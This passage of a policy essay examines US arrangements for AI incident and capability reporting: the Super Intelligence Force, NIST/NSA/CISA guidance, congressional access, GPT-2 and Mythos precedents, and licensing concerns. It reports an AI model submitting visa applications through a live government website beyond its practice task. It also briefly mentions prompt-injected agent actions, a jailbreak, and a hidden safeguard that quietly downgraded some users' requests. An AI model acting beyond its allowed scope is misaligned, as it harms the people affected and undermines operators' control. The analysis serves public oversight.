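The Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced on 4 October 2026, could put some of this into practice. According to the Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and its vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Vice President Vance and Defense Secretary Hegseth are also members. Sacks and Condoleezza Rice,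 a former secretary of state, take part from outside the government.

The force has 120 days to report to Trump on AI risks, standards for advanced models, civil liberties and the possible effects of excessive regulation. The deadline is 1 February 2027 if the 120 days run from the announcement, or nearer the middle of that month if they run from the first formal meeting in October. The force will also recommend how the government could respond better, including with powers it already has, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026).

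Its reported charter calls for a study of whether the law should require AI companies to notify the government of security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get past their safeguards. The list does not include new capabilities, so unless the force broadens it, any resulting duty would have the same gap as the state laws.

Incidents have dominated the force's work so far. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live State Department website between May and August, after the practice form it was supposed to fill in failed to load. The force then said that developers must disclose such incidents immediately, and at its first formal meeting it put Michael in charge of designing a disclosure process (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Clayton cites the visa case as a reason to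 consider making reports compulsory (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*).

For now the written guidance is voluntary. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (16 October 2026) asks developers to notify the government of incidents in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break its operator's rules or controls. It also defines a near miss as an event that could foreseeably have become such an incident. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* adds that actions caused by an outside attacker's hidden instructions count as instructed, so they fall outside the definition of an incident. A test that shows a model to be exceptionally good at hacking would also fall outside it, as long as the model did what its testers asked.

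Some companies may be wary of the people involved. Michael defended the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, and he is now designing the channel through which Anthropic would report its failures. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the Justice Department's own AI task force is the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force and also organises the department's civil and criminal enforcement on AI. A company could reasonably wonder whether prosecutors will read its reports. Pilots had the same worry about the FAA, so NASA receives their reports instead.

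On 3 December members of the force met representatives of the companies that had signed the White House accord and agreed on deadlines for carrying out its promises. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company is to form an internal monitoring team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls should be in place by 31 January 2027, and each board committee aims to meet by then to review compliance. These steps should help companies notice problems sooner.

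Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, told CNN that the force lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress. Her criticism is fair, because a later president could dissolve the force as easily as Trump ended the reporting duty in Biden's order. Still, the force gives companies a senior official to call. In the spring, agencies had waited for guidance that did not come, whereas in December Clayton, the White House and the two companies at least spoke on the same day.

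### What legislators can see

Congress would have to pass a law to create any lasting duty to report capabilities, and fund the staff to read the reports, but most of its members see very little of the evidence. Their office entitles them to receive classified information without a security clearance, but the executive branch and committee rules determine what they get, and the intelligence committees get the most. Members' aides do need clearances, and many lack the highest ones. A member may therefore hear a classified briefing on a model's test results and be unable to discuss it with the one aide who understands AI. In the United Kingdom, a single committee of Parliament handles most secret intelligence, and other members rely largely on what the government and UK AISI publish. State legislators in California and New York have no regular access to federal secrets, although their states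 passed the main American reporting laws.

Policymakers have fewer public sources now that CAISI has stopped publishing its results. In 1995, Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had explained technical subjects to members. The Government Accountability Office and the Congressional Research Service now do some of that work, but they take months. Members otherwise depend on hearings, the press and briefings by companies with an interest in the outcome.

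Egan and colleagues propose regular reports to Congress from a working group on AI and national security, which the White House science office and the National Security Council would lead together. Members need to know whether the warning system works, but they rarely need to know within days that a particular model is dangerous, because they can't pass a law that quickly. A report every three months could state how many models the government tested, how long before release it got them, how many alarms it raised, how many of these proved real, and how many days passed before someone decided what to do. The report could be unclassified, since these figures would be of little help to an attacker.

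Serious cases need a faster route. A 2014 law requires federal agencies to notify Congress within seven days of having reason to conclude that they have suffered a major information-security incident. Congress could extend this requirement to capability warnings that have passed a second test. The agency could send the details to the committees with secure facilities and a version without secrets to everyone else.

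## The case for closer ties between government and developers, and the objections

People who want closer ties between governments and AI developers disagree about how much of the cooperation should be compulsory, but most of them rely on some version of the same argument:

1. Developers hold information that officials need.
2. Early notice gives defenders time they can use.
3. Governments hold threat intelligence that developers lack.
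4. Officials who hear early are less likely to overreact.

If all four premises are true, sharing information sooner should make surprises rarer and less harmful. Critics mostly object to the side effects of doing so, but some of the premises are also weaker than others.

### Testing the premises

#### What developers know

Bailey calls the government's difficulty with frontier AI "fundamentally an information problem", because officials can only react to capabilities they did not see coming. CSET adds that the US government helped fund and develop earlier technologies but has much less insight into frontier AI.

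The encryption weaknesses that developers reported in 2026 support this premise, since OpenAI and Anthropic say these weaknesses have always existed. Government cryptographers had studied the same mathematics for decades. They may have secretly known of some weaknesses, but no public evidence suggests that they did.

However, developers can't report what they haven't noticed. Anthropic discovered its model's visa applications only in late September, months after the first one, so officials would not have learned of them sooner even with closer ties.

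#### Time to act

Early notice helps only people who can act on it. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) accepts that temporarily holding Mythos back may have been right, but argues that governments are focusing on restricting models when they should be strengthening the systems that models could attack. It notes that the administration proposed cutting CISA's 2027 budget by $700 million, about 27 per cent of the agency's 2026 funding. Senate appropriators instead proposed an increase of about $77 million, according to MeriTalk.

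The notice about encryption was useful but far too short for a full fix. An executive order from June gives federal agencies until 2035 to finish moving to post-quantum encryption. Matishak and Martin report that, in the meantime, the NSA has told operators of sensitive networks to remove several unapproved encryption methods. It also suggested using longer keys with established methods where an upgrade isn't yet possible.

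#### What governments know

CSET argues that intelligence agencies can help developers protect their models from foreign spies, and that government scientists can test for dangers companies can't assess alone. For example, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which can draw on classified weapons knowledge, tests Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks.

The government's advantage is less clear in ordinary cybercrime. In June, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine described the growing threat from AI-assisted attacks, drawing mainly on evidence from companies. The security firm CrowdStrike had counted 89 per cent more attacks by adversaries using AI than a year earlier. Google had identified its first case of an attacker using an AI-developed technique to exploit an unpublished flaw.

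#### Whether early notice prevents overreaction

This premise has the weakest support. By June 2026, US officials had known about Mythos for more than two months, and the government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards. Officials still imposed export controls three days after Fable 5 launched. A defender could answer that they were reacting to Anthropic's longer customer list and the jailbreak Amazon reported, and that they say they learned of both late.

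In December officials consulted the companies beforehand and did not publicly restrict anyone's model, but their statements still confused experts and investors. A US official told Caputo and colleagues that terrible scenarios were less likely "as long as the private sector and the government work together". The official may be right, but was defending the government's own handling of the matter. These two cases suggest that early notice helps calm officials if it covers what later alarms them, but doesn't ensure a clear public message.

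### Alarms as publicity

A developer that warns about its own model also advertises it, and may hope to influence the rules that follow. The best-known disputed case is GPT-2, a model that writes text, which OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. OpenAI released only a version less than a tenth the size of the full model, because it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. Some journalists had tried the model before the announcement, and news outlets ran headlines calling it too dangerous to release. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping the model, spreading fear and preventing other scientists from reproducing the work.

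OpenAI called its decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model on 5 November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two researchers from Brown University had published their own model of the same size, which they estimated cost about $50,000 in computing. OpenAI's decision had therefore kept a model of that size from the public for about six months.

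The lack of obvious harm after November suggests that OpenAI overestimated the danger of this model. Its broader worry was more reasonable, since later models did make spam and impersonation easier. OpenAI also used the announcement to urge governments to track AI capabilities more systematically. A critic could call that lobbying, though it was also good advice. Governments had no institute for testing such models in 2019, so officials had no independent results to check OpenAI's claims against.

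Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who were involved when OpenAI initially held back the full GPT-2, later co-founded Anthropic, which gave sceptics an obvious precedent when Anthropic held back Mythos Preview. But this time UK AISI tested the model within weeks and confirmed much of what Anthropic had said about its hacking ability. Anthropic also gave up sales of a finished product, whereas OpenAI was not selling GPT-2. That makes Anthropic's warning more believable, though restricting a product can also make customers want it more.

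An announcement can cause needless alarm even when the developer has told the government first. Anthropic shared its theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption with the US government and a group of outside cryptographers before publishing it, and said the attack had no practical consequences for today's security. Matishak and Martin report that the announcement still provoked a backlash among security experts.

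### When "voluntary" becomes compulsory

Executive Order 14409 says that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, but critics on the right and left think the administration has created a licensing system anyway. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) makes this argument, as does the left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The free-market James Madison Institute warns that if White House approval is all that stands between a developer and its revenue, an administration can demand concessions. These may serve the public at first but could later restrict what models are allowed to output.

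OpenAI's experience in June is good evidence for this objection. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the company, under pressure from the administration, at first limited its GPT-5.6 models to organisations the government had vetted. OpenAI said this process should not become "the long-term default" but accepted it as the best way to reach a wider release.

The best reply is that the voluntary testing framework did not cause this pressure, because officials did not finish it until August. An administration can ask a company to delay a model with or without a testing scheme, and a written scheme with a time limit might even restrain the administration. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that courts would quickly block a permit system that had no basis in statute, and that the order cites no such basis. But if a company gives in to an informal request,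 a court has little to review. The June restrictions also ended within three weeks, sooner than most lawsuits would finish.

In October, officials again left it unclear whether reporting was mandatory. The Super Intelligence Force called incident reporting "not optional", but Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, note that its statement did not explain what penalties companies would face. A week later, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the three agencies' written guidance still treated reporting as voluntary. Companies could not have told from these two documents what would happen if they failed to report an incident.

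### Secrecy and political control

Some secrecy is necessary, because a full account of how a model broke into a network would help attackers. CSET also sees a case for keeping rivals unsure for a time about what the best models can do, so that policymakers can prepare. But it sees strong reasons to publish even fairly sensitive findings, because researchers and civil society could then respond too, and other countries would have less cause for mistrust.

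American officials have kept much more than test details secret. The rules of the voluntary testing scheme were still unpublished in October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) asked whether they prevent developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Allies can't plan their own testing around these rules without seeing them. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that a classified threshold may let officials expand or narrow their reviews without telling the public.

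AP compares this with car safety, where the US traffic safety agency crashes cars into walls, analyses the damage and publishes the data. The agency has less reason for secrecy than a team that tests models' hacking skills, because crash data do not help anyone cause a crash. Still, UK AISI publishes success rates without giving attackers instructions. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, told AP that treating model safety as a matter of national security and executive secrecy overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

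Secrecy also makes political interference harder to detect. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told AP that she wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to set policy. CAISI's staff, however, now reportedly answer informally to the White House. The Stimson Center notes that the restrictions on Anthropic's models followed the company's public clash with the Pentagon. It warns that officials could use model reviews and export controls to discipline companies as well as to protect the public.

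The best reply is that voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. Punishment is also unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the administration restricted OpenAI in June too, and OpenAI had no comparable dispute with the Pentagon. But the critics' fear is reasonable, because the Pentagon's supply-chain designation of Anthropic shows that officials will use security powers in a dispute over how they may use a product.

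### Who gets early access

Early access gives a company time to repair its software, but can also give it a commercial advantage. Anthropic's named partners in Project Glasswing included some of the world's largest technology companies. The Stimson Center argues that such arrangements concentrate power in a few companies and agencies.

Supporters can reply that when large companies fix their software, everyone who uses it is protected. A rural hospital gets a safer web browser even if it never has access to the model that found the flaw. This argument is weaker for systems that only the hospital uses, since nobody else has a reason to check them.

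Developers can also use safety restrictions to hold back competitors. When Anthropic released Fable 5, its safeguards passed certain risky requests to a weaker model. Users got a notice unless the system flagged a request as possible distillation, which means training another model to imitate Fable's answers. AI researchers accused Anthropic of misleading users and hampering open research. The company apologised and made this safeguard visible two days after the launch.

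Staged access is poorly suited to open-weight developers. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't recall them or limit them to approved customers, so all testing and early repairs have to happen before release. A small company may also lack the staff and secure facilities for a classified review. Most small developers would stay below the threshold for now, but more will cross it as powerful models become cheaper to train.

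Leaving out open-weight models would create a large gap. The Stimson Center cites an estimate by the researcher Nathan Lambert that these models trail the frontier by six to nine months. By that measure, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would arrive between October 2026 and January 2027, slightly later than UK AISI's figures suggest. Restricting American open-weight models would not prevent this, since Chinese developers could still publish theirs. The Stimson Center also thinks sudden American restrictions, such as the Fable shutdown, encourage other countries to choose Chinese AI.

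### What better design could fix

Independence would reduce the risk of political control. The office that receives capability reports could have a director with a fixed term and, like NASA when it receives pilots' safety reports, no power to punish those who report. Outside assessors could check its technical work. An administration could still weaken the office by cutting its budget or leaving the director's post empty, as the current administration has done at CAISI.

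**Publishing test results after a delay** would remove much of the secrecy and make it riskier for developers to exaggerate their warnings. For example, 90 days after a model's general release, the testing centre could publish the model's success rates and the date its testers got access, while withholding details of any unrepaired flaws. Researchers could then check whether a company's warning had matched the evidence and whether officials had hidden an awkward result. But the results would come too late for allies and small utilities that need to prepare, so they would still depend on confidential warnings.

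Treating developers equally would make favouritism harder. Officials could publish the criteria for trusted partners and apply the same threshold and time limits to every developer, including any that are suing the government. They could also lend testing facilities to small developers that can't afford their own.

None of this would remove the government's informal power. The government buys AI systems, controls exports and can open investigations, so a company may agree to a request that no law supports. Foreign developers could ignore the arrangement, and a company could still time its announcements to get the most publicity.

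### If one side stops cooperating

The difference between voluntary and mandatory arrangements matters most when a company or an administration no longer wants to take part.

| Arrangement | Example | If a company stops cooperating | If an administration stops cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Testing agreements; Executive Order 14409 | Officials lose access and have only persuasion or powers from other laws | Testing stops, though companies can still publish or work with outside evaluators |
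| Mandatory under an executive order | President Biden's reporting duty | Officials can try to enforce the duty | The president can revoke it in a day |
| Mandatory review under a statute | The American AI Security Act, a House bill | The company would break the law by releasing an unreviewed model | The law remains, and a company can release its model if the government misses its deadline |
| Mixed | A legal duty to report, with voluntary testing | Officials still get the company's test results | Reports still arrive, but officials may ignore them |

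Voluntary arrangements can outlast compulsory ones. The reporting duty in Biden's order ended on Trump's first day back in office, while the voluntary testing agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic had signed in 2024 survived. Bailey concludes that rules based on executive orders disappear when the government changes, but the technical work continues because every government needs it. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* calls for legislation because one administration can easily undo another's executive measures.

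Voluntary access can also fail when a third party intervenes. When the White House asked developers to delay UK AISI's access in September 2026, the institute had no legal power to insist. The European Commission, by contrast, can fine a developer that refuses its requests for documents, even if the US government objects.

If Congress passed the American AI Security Act, a later president could not revoke it alone. The NSA would also receive information about each model's training, safety tests and deployment plans. But because the NSA's recommendations would generally bind developers, an administration would have more power in a dispute with a company than it has now. The bill's time limits would protect the company if the NSA did nothing, but they might not help if the NSA made unreasonable demands.

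A duty to report gives officials less power over companies, because a developer can send its report and release the model without waiting for permission. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research organisation, says that voluntary reports "have proven insufficient" and wants mandatory incident reporting, powers to investigate serious incidents and more information about internal deployments. Congress could add a short capability report to these duties and leave hands-on testing voluntary. If it also required companies to send the reports to a congressional committee, an administration could not quietly ignore them.

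This mixed arrangement would preserve the most if either side withdrew, but officials would still lose access to the model and have to rely on the developer's own tests. A company that feared new restrictions could report as little as the law allowed. It would be especially unlikely to mention early suspicions that its engineers had not yet tested, even though those may give officials the longest notice.
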